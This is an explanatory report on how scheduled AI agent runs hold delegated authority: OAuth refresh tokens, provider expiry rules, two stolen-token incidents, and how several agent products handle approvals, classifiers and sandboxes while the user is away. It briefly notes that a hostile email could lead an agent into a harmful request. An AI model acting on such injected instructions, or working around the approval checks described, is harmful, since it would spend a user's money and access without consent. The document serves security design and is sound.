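# Credentials and delegated permissions in scheduled AI agent runs

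## What is a scheduled agent run, and what authority does it need?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. The model gets a goal and a list of tools. It writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model continues from there. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any such request that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or act on information. Reading an inbox and paying a bill are both tool invocations.

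A session is one stretch of an agent's work. It consists of the conversation so far, the tool results, and the tools the agent can use. Usually a person opens the session and can watch it. A scheduled run is a session that a timer or other trigger, rather than the user, starts later. The scheduling session is the one in which the agent created the schedule, either at the user's request or on its own initiative. The fire time is when the scheduled run starts.

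A schedule entry connects the two sessions. It is a small record that the product stores until the run is due. Anthropic describes the entry in Claude Code, its coding agent, as a saved configuration made up of a prompt, one or more code repositories, a set of connectors and at least one trigger. A connector is a stored link between an agent product and an outside service such as mail or a code host. The trigger can be a clock time, a call from another program, or an event such as a newly proposed code change.

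A user can schedule an agent run by filling in a form or just asking in chat. In Anthropic's example, a message tells Claude to read a channel's open threads every weekday at 9am and post a status line for each. The agent can also help set up the schedule. OpenAI's *Automations*, the documentation for scheduled work in its coding agent Codex, describes how Codex drafts the prompt and picks the type of schedule. It also describes how a skill, a stored set of instructions for one kind of job, could set up a recurring check on a code change without a separate request for a schedule. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent that schedules its own work sessions. By default, that agent is limited to 20 autonomous cycles an hour and 500,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) an hour. These limits cap how much the agent does but don't restrict what it is permitted to do.

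### Ana's invoices, and what Friday's session receives

Ana works in the accounts office of a small company. On Monday she asks her assistant, an agent of this kind, to pay supplier invoices under 500 euros every Friday at 09:00. Her session can read and send mail, read files, and make payments of up to 5,000 euros each. The assistant creates a schedule entry, and Ana closes the window. On Friday a run starts while she is on a train.

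In many products, each scheduled run is a new session that receives the saved prompt but not the conversation behind it. Suppose Ana mentioned on Monday that she disputes one supplier's latest bill. Friday's session will have that information only if the assistant wrote it into the prompt or the dispute turns up in the mail. Anthropic therefore tells users of its cloud tasks to write a prompt that is self-contained and explicit about what success looks like. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, starts each of its "isolated" jobs in a fresh session with no earlier conversation. Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* describes cron jobs (the traditional Unix name for timed jobs) that also run in fresh agent sessions.

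In the other arrangement, the run continues an old session. OpenAI offers this in Codex as a thread automation, which returns to the same conversation on a recurring schedule with its context in place. Anthropic's version works within an open Claude Code session. The saved prompt runs between the user's turns, and Claude can schedule its own next run from one minute to one hour ahead. OpenClaw's *Automation and tasks* lists both arrangements as settings of one scheduler, so the same job can run in the main session, a fresh one, the session that was current when the user created the job, or a named session that keeps its history between runs.

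A continued session still contains Ana's remark about the disputed bill, every "yes, go ahead" she typed on Monday, and all the mail the assistant read that day, including mail from strangers. But this extra context does not give the session more authority. Her approvals can remain in the transcript long after her employer has taken away her right to make payments.

### Four things that all go by the name of permission

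*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that the computer security field still relies on, defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading as opposed to writing. It defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and which is therefore the unit of accountability. People use "permission" much more loosely when they talk about agents. When Ana says that her assistant "has permission" to pay the invoices, she could mean any of four things, each with a different source.

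Ana's job gives her the right to pay suppliers from the company account through the payment service. Her employer and the service decide her rights there, and she would have them even if she had never used an agent.

Delegated authority is what an agent may do in a service on behalf of a user who has those rights. Ana created it when she connected the payment service to her assistant. The product holds this authority as stored credentials, usually including a refresh token, which a program can exchange for new short-lived credentials without Ana present. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack sufficient delegated authority for a specific request. For example, Ana's assistant could present a valid credential for a 3,000-euro payment that she never asked for, and the payment service would not detect anything unusual.

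An approval is narrower because it is a decision about a particular action, such as paying one supplier a specific amount. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses a bank example to separate approval from the power to pay. In one version of the bank, a case handler can pay a client directly. In another, the case handler can only request a payment and a reviewer can only approve one, so neither can move money alone. The client can get paid in both versions, but the second requires two people to take part.

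Chen and colleagues then measured the same difference in real agent programs, using a list of 599 outcomes such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a credentials file. With Codex set to ask for approval, the agent could bring about 597 of the 599, but 279 of these also needed the user. With Codex set to full access, the agent could bring about all 599 without the user. So turning approvals off mainly removed the need for the user and added almost nothing to what the system could do. If a run starts at 09:00 on Friday while the user is on a train, the product has to handle actions that would normally need her by waiting, letting another reviewer decide, or going ahead without one.

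The last item is the instruction itself, "pay supplier invoices under 500 euros". It defines the agent's task, but it cannot make a payment service accept a payment, and it is a poor substitute for approval. According to Anthropic, when a trigger fires, the session treats the saved prompt as its assignment, but the trigger shows only that an authorized session on the user's account stored the prompt earlier. The prompt "can't act as approval or consent for actions during the run".

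Other documentation conflates instructions with access. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* describes long-lived written instructions, such as to compile and send a weekly report every Friday, as a grant of "permanent operating authority". This is a fair description of how an agent will behave, but it is misleading about access, because a mail service that has withdrawn the account's right to send will refuse the report however the standing order is worded. OpenClaw's *Automations* is more careful about one access setting that a user can attach to a job. It states that saving the choice "does not grant access" and that the current role, account and runtime grants still apply when the job runs.

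*AZOWL AgentOps* (Hong, 2026) describes a company's own framework for deployed agents, which keeps separate records of the sender's permission to create work, the tools the executing agent may use, and the approval of a particular action. The evidence for the framework is thin (28 synthetic runs, with mock services used for write operations), but separate records seem sensible because without them nobody can tell which permission is missing.

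### How each can lapse while the others remain

Suppose that on Wednesday Ana moves to the sales department, and her employer removes her right to pay suppliers. The connector, the prompt and the schedule entry for Friday stay the same. On Friday, the payment fails if the payment service looks up Ana's rights when the request arrives, but it may well go through if the service relies on what it recorded when she connected her account.

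Alternatively, Ana's rights may stay the same while the stored credential expires. She can then still log in and pay by hand, but the assistant can no longer pay for her. A scheduled instruction can remain in place without the authority it needs. With Anthropic's cloud tasks, for example, if the user's connection to the code host GitHub is missing or expired when a run is due, the task skips its runs for up to 72 hours. If the user reconnects within that time, the task resumes automatically. Otherwise it turns off, and the user has to turn it back on.

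Approvals can lapse in less obvious ways. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes a case in which an agent prepares a software deployment and someone then revokes the only approval for it, but the deployment can still be executed. In tests with LangChain, a framework for building agents, the ordinary path carried out 28 writes in 23 test runs after the authority for them had gone. The model had no turn between the change and the write, so better judgement by the model could not have stopped any of them. An approval can also stop fitting the action without anyone revoking it. Hong tested a delivery whose address changed after a person had approved it, and both systems in the comparison blocked it. The approval was still on file, but it was for the original address. An invoice whose bank details change between Ana's approval and the payment would raise the same problem.

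The instruction can also end while all the access stays. If Ana pauses the entry on Thursday, no run starts on Friday, but the assistant can still reach her mailbox and her company's money in any other session. A paused cloud task in Claude Code keeps its whole configuration. Anthropic makes recurring tasks inside an open session expire automatically after seven days, to limit how long a forgotten one can run. Expiry deletes the task but leaves the user's connectors unchanged.

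### Consent, scheduling, fire time

Three moments matter in Ana's case, and she is present at two of them.

Ana gave consent in, say, the spring, when she connected her mailbox, her files and the payment service to the assistant and agreed to what it could do there. She had no particular task in mind, so she agreed to a range of things that might prove useful. Scheduling happened on Monday, when she described the task. She knew what she wanted done, but not which invoices would arrive. Fire time is Friday at 09:00, when the invoices have arrived but Ana isn't present.

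The first Friday run comes four days after Ana's consent on Monday. But the entry recurs, so about fifty runs a year follow from one act of consent and one act of scheduling, and the last of them happens almost a year after that Monday. Surapani and colleagues' description of a tool invocation includes the chain of principals, the operation, its target and arguments, the delegated scope, evidence of where the request came from, and the time and session context. The assistant could use the same credential and arguments to pay a supplier 320 euros on Monday, with Ana watching, and again on a Friday in November. Only the time and session would distinguish the two requests, so the description of a scheduled payment needs to include them.

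The usual standard for how much authority the Friday run should have is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". By that standard, the run needs only a short list of privileges to do what Ana asked.

| Action | Monday's session | Friday's task |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | Yes, to find the invoices |
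| Send mail | Yes | No |
| Read files | Yes | No |
| Make payments | Up to 5,000 euros each | Up to 500 euros each |

The right-hand column assumes that the invoices arrive by mail and that Ana can check the result of a run in the product itself. If she wanted the assistant to write to each supplier after paying, the task would also need permission to send mail, which would add one line to the list. The middle column is fine as a description of Monday. Ana may use the same session for rent and equipment, which would make a 5,000-euro limit reasonable.

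Even the smaller figure limits only each invoice, not a Friday's total. Twelve invoices of 490 euros come to 5,880 euros, more than the largest single payment that Monday's session could make. The payment authority the job needs also varies from week to week. On a Friday when no invoice has come in, it needs none, which neither Ana nor the assistant could have known on Monday.

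## How can a run act for a user who is not signed in?

When Friday's run starts, the assistant requests the week's messages from Ana's mail provider. Ana isn't signed in, and the assistant has never had her password. The provider provides the messages anyway, because Ana agreed to this kind of access in the spring and the assistant has kept the credential it received then.

Large online services mostly handle this through OAuth 2.0, a protocol published in 2012 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. OAuth lets a person give one company's program limited access to an account at another company. The OAuth working group's charter, which accompanies the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*, gives the example of a photo-sharing site whose users let a separate printing site fetch their private pictures without giving it control of their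 accounts. If a program held Ana's password instead, it could do anything in her mailbox that she can do, and to stop it she would have to change the password everywhere she uses it.

### From the consent screen to Friday morning

In OAuth's vocabulary the assistant is a client. The mail provider runs an authorization server, which issues credentials, and a resource server, which holds the mail and accepts those credentials. This is what happened when Ana connected her mailbox:

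1. Ana clicked a "connect" button, and the assistant sent her browser to the provider's authorization server. The link carried the assistant's client ID (the name under which it is registered with the provider), a return address, and the scopes it wanted. A scope is a named set of permissions, such as reading mail.
2. Ana signed in on the provider's own page. The provider then showed her a consent screen with the assistant's name and the scopes.
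3. She agreed, and the provider sent her browser back to the assistant's address with an authorization code, a string that works once and expires within minutes.
4. The assistant's server sent the code directly to the authorization server, together with a client secret that proves which application is asking.
5. The authorization server returned an access token, which the assistant presents with each request for mail, and a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens later.

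The browser carries a code rather than the tokens because anything that passes through a browser can leak through its history, a log or a malicious extension. A leaked code is of little use without the client secret, and the tokens travel only between the two servers. Many applications also use Proof Key for Code Exchange. The client generates a random secret, sends a hash of it in the opening request and reveals the secret only when it redeems the code, so nobody else can redeem it.

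To get a refresh token, Ana's assistant had to ask for more than access to her mail. OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth, defines a scope called offline_access, which a client requests to get a refresh token it can use while the user is away. Microsoft's platform issues refresh tokens only to applications that request this scope. The scope does not specify a task or a time of day, so the token Ana consented to works equally well for a payment run on Friday at 09:00 and an unplanned one on Sunday at 03:00.

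When a scheduled run starts, the product can get access to Ana's mail without her involvement. It looks up her refresh token and sends it to the authorization server with the client secret. The server checks that the refresh token is still valid and belongs to this client, then returns a new access token, often good for about an hour. The run uses the access token to read the mail. If the run is still working when that token expires, the product repeats the exchange.

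Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, distinguishes the refresh token from the authorization, which is the user's grant to the client. A refresh token lets the client get new access tokens while that grant lasts, but it neither creates nor renews the grant. Ana's consent in the spring therefore limits every Friday run, however many tokens the assistant has used since.

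The refresh token has to be stored between Monday and Friday. Agarwal, writing for the security company Averlon, describes the usual arrangement, in which Google issues tokens tied to one application's client ID and the application stores them on its own servers so that it can call Google on the user's behalf. Developers call such a store a token vault. It is typically a database of encrypted tokens, indexed by user and service, with a program that exchanges refresh tokens for access tokens and attaches the access tokens to outgoing requests. In a well-built product, the language model never has the token in its context. The model writes a request to read the inbox, and the surrounding program adds the credential. A hostile email might still cause the model to make a harmful request, but it can't cause the model to reveal the token.

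Encrypting the vault protects Ana's token from someone who steals only a copy of the database, but not from someone who takes over the product's servers. The product has to decrypt the token on Friday without Ana's help, so its servers must have access to the key. An attacker who controls those servers can do whatever the Friday run can do.

### Making a stolen copy useless

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who has a copy can use. Refresh tokens have more protection because the authorization server accepts each one only from the client that received it. A thief who copied only Ana's refresh token would still need the assistant's client secret to use it.

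That protection fails for programs that can't store a secret safely, known in OAuth as public clients. Every user of a phone or desktop app gets the same code, so any of them could find a secret stored in it. According to WorkOS, a vendor of sign-in software, public clients' refresh tokens must be either sender-constrained or rotated. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), also known as RFC 9700, is the IETF's current security guidance for OAuth.

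Sender-constraining ties a token to a cryptographic key pair. The client keeps the private key and signs a short proof with it for each request, and the server checks the proof against the public key it has on record. A copied token doesn't work without the private key.

Rotation helps detect stolen refresh tokens. The server issues a new refresh token at every use and cancels the old one. Suppose a thief copies Ana's token on Saturday and uses it on Sunday from a copied installation of the app. The server accepts it and gives the thief a replacement. On Friday the assistant presents the original, which no longer works. This indicates that two parties hold copies, but not which one is the thief, so the server cancels the replacement too. The thief can no longer renew access, and Ana has to connect her mailbox again.

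But in this example the thief could use the token from Sunday to Friday. A program that used the connection every few minutes would have produced the clash on Sunday. If only a weekly job uses Ana's token, the thief can have almost seven days, and the alarm is then a failed run while she is on a train.

Rotation also causes trouble when several jobs share a connection. If two of Ana's jobs start at 09:00 and both present the same refresh token, the slower job's request looks the same as one made with a stolen token. The file-storage company Box allows for this. According to a reply on its support forum, *Refresh token validity period*, each refresh token works once, but if several parts of a program present the same one at the same moment, they all receive the same new pair of tokens.

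Some providers replace refresh tokens without gaining this detection. Microsoft replaces a refresh token at every use but, according to its 2024 documentation, does not revoke the old one. The replacement gives the client a fresh token but does not help detect someone else who holds a copy.

Microsoft also ties a refresh token to a user and a client, but not to a particular resource. The client can exchange the token for access to anything it has permission to reach for that user. If Ana kept both her mail and her files with Microsoft and had given the client access to both, the token that Friday's run uses to find invoices could also open her files, which the job doesn't need. Watson mentions that a client could hold several refresh tokens with different access, which would mean more consent screens and more tokens to manage.

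### How a weekly run keeps its token alive

OAuth 2.0 sets no lifetime for refresh tokens. As Watson points out, its only description of how long they last is "typically long-lasting". Each provider sets its own rule. Some count the time since the program last used the token and others the time since the user last signed in, a difference that matters a great deal for scheduled runs.

Microsoft's default limit for refresh tokens is 24 hours for single-page apps, which run entirely in a browser, and 90 days without use for everything else. Shweta Mathur, a Microsoft employee, confirmed that the 90-day limit applies to unused tokens on the company's question forum under *Does the refresh token expires after 90 days* (2022), where she gave the token's maximum age as "until revoked". Google's limit is six consecutive months without use, according to *Google OAuth invalid grant*, a guide from Nango,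 which sells software for connecting applications.

If Ana connects a Microsoft mailbox on a Monday, day 0, and only the job uses the token, the token would lapse on day 90 without any run. The first Friday run, on day 4, moves the deadline to day 94, and the second, on day 11, moves it to day 101. Each run sets the deadline 90 days ahead, and the next run is due 7 days later, so there are always 83 days to spare. The job could miss eleven Fridays in a row and still get an access token on the twelfth.

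A token that expires after T days without use stays valid as long as the gap between runs is shorter than T. A job that runs once a quarter leaves gaps of 90 to 92 days, so under Microsoft's limit it would lose access within the year unless something else used the token. A job that runs every Friday never loses access, even though it makes many times as many unattended requests.

The table shows how each provider's rule applies to Ana's schedule if she connects on a Monday, only the Friday job uses the connection, and nobody revokes anything.

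| Connection | When the refresh token lapses | What the Friday job can do |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, most applications | 90 days without use | Run indefinitely |
| Microsoft, single-page apps | 24 hours | Fail on the first Friday |
| Google, published applications | Six months without use | Run indefinitely |
| Google, applications in testing | 7 days | Run once |
| Box | 60 days, with a new token at each use | Run indefinitely |
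| Spotify | Six months, then a new sign-in | Run about 26 times |

On 18 June, Spotify announced in *Introducing refresh token expiration* (2026) that users must sign in again after six months. The rule applied to new apps at once and to existing ones from 20 July. Spotify's stated aim is to keep an app's access "relevant and intentional". It is a little strange that a music account has a stricter rule than a mailbox or a payment service, which are more sensitive.

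A limit on disuse clears out abandoned connections. If Ana tries an assistant once and forgets about it, her token expires automatically. But the limit works only because a program's use of the token is normally related to the user's interest in the program. A schedule breaks that link, since the run uses the token every Friday even if Ana has stopped opening the product and reading its reports, or has forgotten about it.

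A connection can also end early for reasons that have little to do with whether Ana wants it. Nango lists a password change as one cause if the token includes access to Gmail, so if Ana changes her Google password on Wednesday, Friday's run can't read her mail. Google also allows each user up to 100 live refresh tokens per client and cancels the oldest without warning when an application exceeds that limit. This would matter to a product that used a separate token for each of many tasks.

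### An expiry date for the consent itself

Under a fixed limit like Spotify's, a run will eventually fail because the user hasn't signed in again, and the product may not detect this until the provider refuses the token. Watson, who works at Google, expects the problem to be worst for programs that run in the background, such as travel or task managers that depend on a calendar or an inbox. He suggests that providers may have avoided offering time-limited access at all because they feared such interruptions.

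His draft would have the authorization server report two numbers, both in seconds, along with the tokens. One, refresh_token_timeout, is how long the client may hold the refresh token without using it. The other, authorization_expires_in, is how long the user's authorization has left. Use of the token resets the timeout but leaves the end of the authorization where it was. The draft also forbids a refresh token to outlast the authorization behind it. If the authorization runs for A days from consent and the limit on disuse is T days, a token that the client refreshes on day t therefore has this long to live:

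min(T, A − t) days

In Watson's example, a token lasts at most 7 days and the authorization lasts 10. A new token issued on day 2 lasts the full 7 days, because the authorization has 8 days left. One issued on day 7 lasts only 3. A client that left the original token unused for 8 days would get an error, even though the authorization had 2 days left.

Suppose Ana's job has a limit of 90 days and an authorization that lasts 180 days, with runs on days 4, 11, 18 and so on. For roughly the first three months, each run renews the token for another 90 days, as before. After that, the authorization ends in less than 90 days, so the token can be renewed only until day 180. The 26th run, on day 179, leaves one day on the token, and the provider refuses the next run on day 186. One consent therefore covers about half a year of Friday runs before someone has to ask Ana again.

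The assistant would have that date from the start. If Ana connected her mailbox in April, it could remind her in September that the connection ends in October, either when she next opens the product or in a separate message. Watson proposes both. He also suggests that providers could offer a page where users extend a grant themselves, and the client would then receive the new date at its next exchange. Without such a warning, the run gets only the error code invalid_grant, which OAuth uses for both expired and revoked tokens. The draft advises starting a new authorization on receiving that code, which is sensible but doesn't help the 09:00 run on Friday if Ana is on a train.

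When one token covers several scopes with different end dates, Watson recommends that the server report the earliest, so a product might ask Ana to renew everything because her calendar access is about to end. The draft also doesn't require providers to set an end date. If a provider lets authorizations run forever, Ana's Friday job would keep its token alive as it does now. The draft aims only to give clients better information, but if the diagnosis about interruptions is right, that could make providers more willing to set limits.

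Watson's draft reached its third revision on 6 July 2026. It is an OAuth working group document in the intended category of informational, so it would not become a binding standard even if the IETF published it. The draft's status page showed that the May revision had not yet gone to the steering group that approves IETF documents. IETF drafts expire after six months unless the author replaces them, so the July revision will expire in early January 2027 if it is not replaced.

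The working group says in its charter that delegation becomes more complex as automated agents act for users, and it lists new ways of authorizing these agents among its current topics. It also aims to send OAuth 2.1, a consolidated version of the protocol, for approval in December 2026.

### What thieves have done with stored tokens

A refresh token works without the user, which makes it useful on Friday morning and also valuable to a thief. Attackers exploited this at two companies that sell AI products, in August 2025 and again in the spring of 2026.

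Drift is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites. Salesloft, which owns Drift, connects it to other systems those businesses use, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. According to the investigators' account in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and copied the contents of several code repositories. The attacker then got into Drift's systems on Amazon Web Services, a cloud platform, and took the OAuth tokens for Drift customers' connections.

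The thefts from customers ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report by Google and its security firm Mandiant (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attacker exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and access keys to other systems. On 9 August the attacker also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesforce accepted the requests because the tokens were valid, not because its own platform had a flaw.

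Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The Hacker News also reported that, by September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them.

Access ended in stages. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out, did not mention stolen tokens. A customer who followed the instructions had no particular reason to look for exposed passwords until Google published its warning on 26 August. On 28 August Google confirmed that mail had been stolen, revoked the tokens for Drift's email connection and disabled the connection.

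Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. It also replaced its centrally managed client keys. Because the OAuth tokens were tied to the client, this invalidated all the affected tokens, including the stolen copies. Customers who had connected Drift through API keys, which are fixed strings outside OAuth, had to revoke the keys themselves at each service.

Salesloft also told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of internet addresses. The attacker's requests came from other addresses, including exit points of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The services still accepted the tokens. A key-bound token would have made this harder, unless the key was stored on the same compromised servers.

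The second company, Context.ai, released an office suite in June 2025 in which AI agents could act in a user's other applications. Trend Micro, a security company, traces the intrusion to malware at Context.ai in about February 2026. Context.ai writes in its *Security Update* (2026) that it found and stopped unauthorized access to its AWS environment in March, then shut the environment down. By then the intruder had probably taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of the suite's users. Context.ai learned this only in April, partly from Vercel, a hosting platform for websites and applications.

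Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up for the suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. The attacker appears to have used a stolen token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, moved to the employee's Vercel account and into internal systems, and decrypted some customers' environment variables, which are stored settings that often include passwords and keys. The attacker could read the variables that customers had not marked as sensitive.

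Vercel has not said how many customers were affected. It first identified a "limited subset" and later found a small number of additional accounts. It also warned that the wider compromise of Context.ai's application could affect hundreds of users across many organizations. The Hacker News (2026) reported that someone using the name ShinyHunters claimed the attack and offered the data for $2 million.

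It is less clear how the attacker's access ended here than in the Drift case. Context.ai's shutdown in March closed the place where the tokens had been stored, but a copied Google token remains valid until it expires or Google cancels it. Neither company's statement gives the date the stolen token stopped working. On 19 April, Vercel published the client ID of Context.ai's application so that other administrators could check for it.

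Neither the report by Larsen and colleagues nor the statements from Vercel and Context.ai mention a schedule. In both cases the attacker took tokens from a company's servers and used them directly, without waiting for a scheduled job to run. The incidents show the harm long-lived tokens can cause, but they don't reveal a fault in scheduling. A website chatbot that answers visitors at night needs stored access just as much as Ana's Friday job does.

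It is less clear that shorter token lifetimes would have helped. Drift's connections were presumably in regular use, so a rule that expired unused tokens would have cancelled few of them, and a thief's own requests can keep a token from counting as unused. Even a fixed limit of six months would have done little. If customers' connection dates had been spread evenly over the half-year, about 6% of the tokens would have expired during the eleven days of known theft.

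The Context.ai case is different because people try a new office suite and abandon it. If someone connected a Google account in June 2025, used the product for an afternoon and never came back, their token would have stopped working by the end of the year, well before the intrusion, provided the product didn't use it in the meantime. If they had left a weekly report running, the token would still have been valid in February.

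## What authority do current products give a scheduled run?

Ana could set up her Friday payments in several existing products. In most of them, the run would act as Ana, using connections she has already made. The products differ in how many of those connections the run gets, whether it can stop to ask her before it pays, and what happens after a connection or her own access ends.

Claude Code has two kinds of scheduled task. A cloud task runs on Anthropic's servers, while a desktop task runs on the user's computer and starts only if the app is open and the computer is awake. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* covers scheduled work in a general-purpose assistant. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* covers an experimental agent that works in connected apps and a web browser. Archestra's *Scheduled Tasks* describes scheduled jobs on an open-source agent platform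 for companies, and Glean's *Schedule triggers* describes them on a commercial one.

Most of this documentation dates from November 2026. Google's is from May and Archestra's from June, so those two products may have changed since. "Unclear" in the table means the company's page on scheduling doesn't give a clear answer.

| Product | Whose identity | Connections by default | Who can edit it | Can it stop for approval? | When a connection lapses |
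|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, cloud | The user's | All the user's connectors | The user | Yes, in some cases | Without GitHub, it skips runs for up to 72 hours, then turns off |
| Claude Code, desktop | Unclear | Unclear | The user | Yes | Unclear |
| ChatGPT | The user's | The user's connected apps | The user | Yes, the task pauses | Unclear; OpenAI advises checking the connection |
| Gemini Agent | Unclear | Connected apps and signed-in websites | The user | For some browser tasks | Unclear |
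| Archestra | The creator's | Unclear | The creator and administrators | Unclear | Unclear |
| Glean | That of the user who set the schedule | The tools in the agent | The user edits the schedule, the builder edits the agent | It emails the user | The run fails silently |

### Claude Code's cloud tasks

If Ana used a cloud task, anything it did through her connected accounts would appear as her own work. Anthropic's examples are code changes that carry the user's GitHub name and Slack messages that come from the user's linked account. A payment would presumably carry Ana's name too, so her colleagues couldn't tell from those records whether she or the task had paid a supplier.

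A new task includes every connector Ana has when she creates it. Her job needs only the mailbox and the payment service, so she would have to open the advanced settings and remove the connector to her files and any others. Anthropic advises users to do this. If Ana accepts the defaults, the run gets the widest access the product can give it, contrary to the principle of least privilege.

A practical argument for that default is that a run without a connector it needs will fail while the user is away, and she may not notice for a week, whereas a spare connector can go unused. But a spare connector is harmless only if the model never uses it, and the user isn't there to check.

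Removing connectors also gives only coarse control. An included connector can write as well as read, so the connection that lets the run find invoices in Ana's mailbox also lets it send mail from her address. Choosing the payment connector doesn't set the 500-euro limit, which appears only in the prompt.

Each cloud task also has an environment, a group of settings that includes which internet addresses the session can reach. By default, the session can reach mainly package registries, cloud providers and common development sites. Connector traffic goes through Anthropic's servers instead of the session's own network access, so a task that can reach almost no websites can still read Ana's mail.

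During 2026 Anthropic stopped enforcing a limit on where a task could push code. According to Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*, the documentation for the same feature, at the start of June a task could push only to branches (separate lines of changes in a code repository) whose names began with "claude/", unless the user switched on a repository setting that lifted the limit. By November, Claude still used such branches unless the prompt directed it elsewhere, and Anthropic referred users who wanted a firm limit to GitHub's branch rules.

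When a scheduled task runs on Anthropic's servers, GitHub applies those rules to the access the user has connected. If a repository administrator can bypass a rule, the rule doesn't stop her scheduled task. The June setting gave a run less access than its user had, at least by default, while under the November arrangement a run has largely the same limits on GitHub as its user.

### From no prompts to a classifier

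Anthropic's June documentation stated that a run had "no approval prompts" and that Claude could use every tool from an included connector, including those that write, without asking. Ana would have had no control over a payment after she saved the task.

By November, a new cloud run normally started in what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which a classifier model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for the user. A run in this mode still stops to ask the user when an action matches an "ask" rule or when the number of actions the classifier has blocked reaches a threshold. The permission prompt stays in the run's session until someone answers it.

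On Friday, the classifier might allow a payment of 320 euros and block one of 480. A single block doesn't end the run, so the assistant could continue with the next invoice. If the blocks continued, the run would stop, and Ana would have to open it from the task's page to answer the prompt. Anthropic doesn't say there whether she would get a notification. If she didn't see the prompt until Monday, the remaining suppliers would have waited all weekend for payment.

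A classifier is better than no check, but it can't replace Ana's knowledge of the invoices. If Friday's session has no record that Ana disputes a bill, the classifier can't distinguish that payment from any other. Anthropic also doesn't treat the saved prompt as her consent.

Users also can't easily predict which of these rules a task will follow, because they can't choose a permission mode when they create it. If the user's organisation has turned auto mode off, or the chosen model doesn't support it, the run keeps the mode it launched in, but the page doesn't say which mode that would be for a new task. If a run continues an existing thread in a project (Anthropic's term for work spread over several cloud sessions), it uses the thread's current mode.

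A run's authority can also depend on what triggered it. During a scheduled run in Accept edits mode, Claude can publish a new web page, visible only to the user, without asking. It asks first if a call from another program or a GitHub event started the run. Anthropic doesn't give a reason, but someone other than the user could have caused those runs.

### How other products handle an absent user

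Claude Code's desktop tasks rely more on the user's answers to permission prompts. Each task has its own permission mode, and a run that needs permission stalls until the user responds in its session. To avoid this, Anthropic suggests running a new task once by hand and choosing "always allow" at each prompt, so that later runs skip most of them. Some tools don't offer that option and require approval for every call, so a payment tool of that kind would stall Ana's job every Friday until she responded.

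In ChatGPT, a scheduled task may need approval before it sends a message or changes outside data. If it does, it pauses until the user reviews the action. OpenAI doesn't list which actions need approval. That depends partly on permissions, which users manage on personal accounts and administrators can control in company workspaces.

According to documentation from May 2026, OpenAI's Codex automations, by contrast, run without asking for approval wherever the organisation's policy allows it. They rely on a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach. In read-only mode, tool calls that would change files or use the network fail. With full access, Codex can change files, run commands and use the network without asking, which OpenAI describes as an "elevated risk" for background work.

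A sandbox suits an absent user because it allows or blocks an action without waiting for her approval. But Codex automations use the user's default sandbox settings, which also apply to her other work. OpenAI doesn't say when a run reads those settings. If it reads them when it starts, as the wording suggests, a user who switches to full access for an experiment on Wednesday and forgets to switch back also gives Friday's automation full access.

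Google advises users not to schedule important or sensitive tasks, because someone who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended action, although some browser tasks may still need the user's confirmation. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* gives similar advice about a separate agent with its own schedules. Ana's payments are clearly the kind of task Google has in mind, but the advice helps her only if she has read it.

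Glean lets a tool that changes data run in the background only if an administrator has made it eligible and the agent's builder has set that step to run without confirmation. If a run reaches a step that still needs confirmation, Glean emails the user, and the step can't finish unless there is a way to approve it.

Glean's *Security Best Practices for Scheduled Triggers Agents* gives administrators the job of explicitly choosing which of these tools may run unattended. However, new custom actions and tools from newly connected Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers are eligible unless an administrator objects. MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The no-confirmation boxes for newly added tools start unticked, so the builder usually makes the only active choice about whether these additions may run unattended.

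### When a connection or the owner's access lapses

Claude Code's rule for a missing GitHub connection affects weekly tasks differently from hourly ones. Suppose a user's connection expires on Thursday night and her weekly task, due at 09:00 on Friday, skips its run. If the 72 hours count from the skipped run, the task turns off at 09:00 on Monday, before its next run is due. If she reconnects that afternoon, she must turn the task back on herself. An hourly task would have had about 72 chances to resume in that time.

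That rule covers only GitHub. If another connector stops working, the run's transcript shows that its tools were missing, but Anthropic can still list the run as succeeded, because that status describes how the session ended and not whether Claude did the work. A run that couldn't open Ana's mailbox might therefore be listed as succeeded, and she would have to read the transcript to find the problem, unless one of the product's warnings about the last run covered it.

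Other companies also leave much of the checking to the user. If a task that responds to events in an app stops responding, OpenAI advises checking for a pending approval and confirming that the app is still connected. Glean's *Agent identity* states that an unattended run depends on the user's token and "fails silently when it expires". Glean has a reason to stress this weakness, since it is promoting an alternative in which an agent has its own credentials, but the weakness is in Glean's own default.

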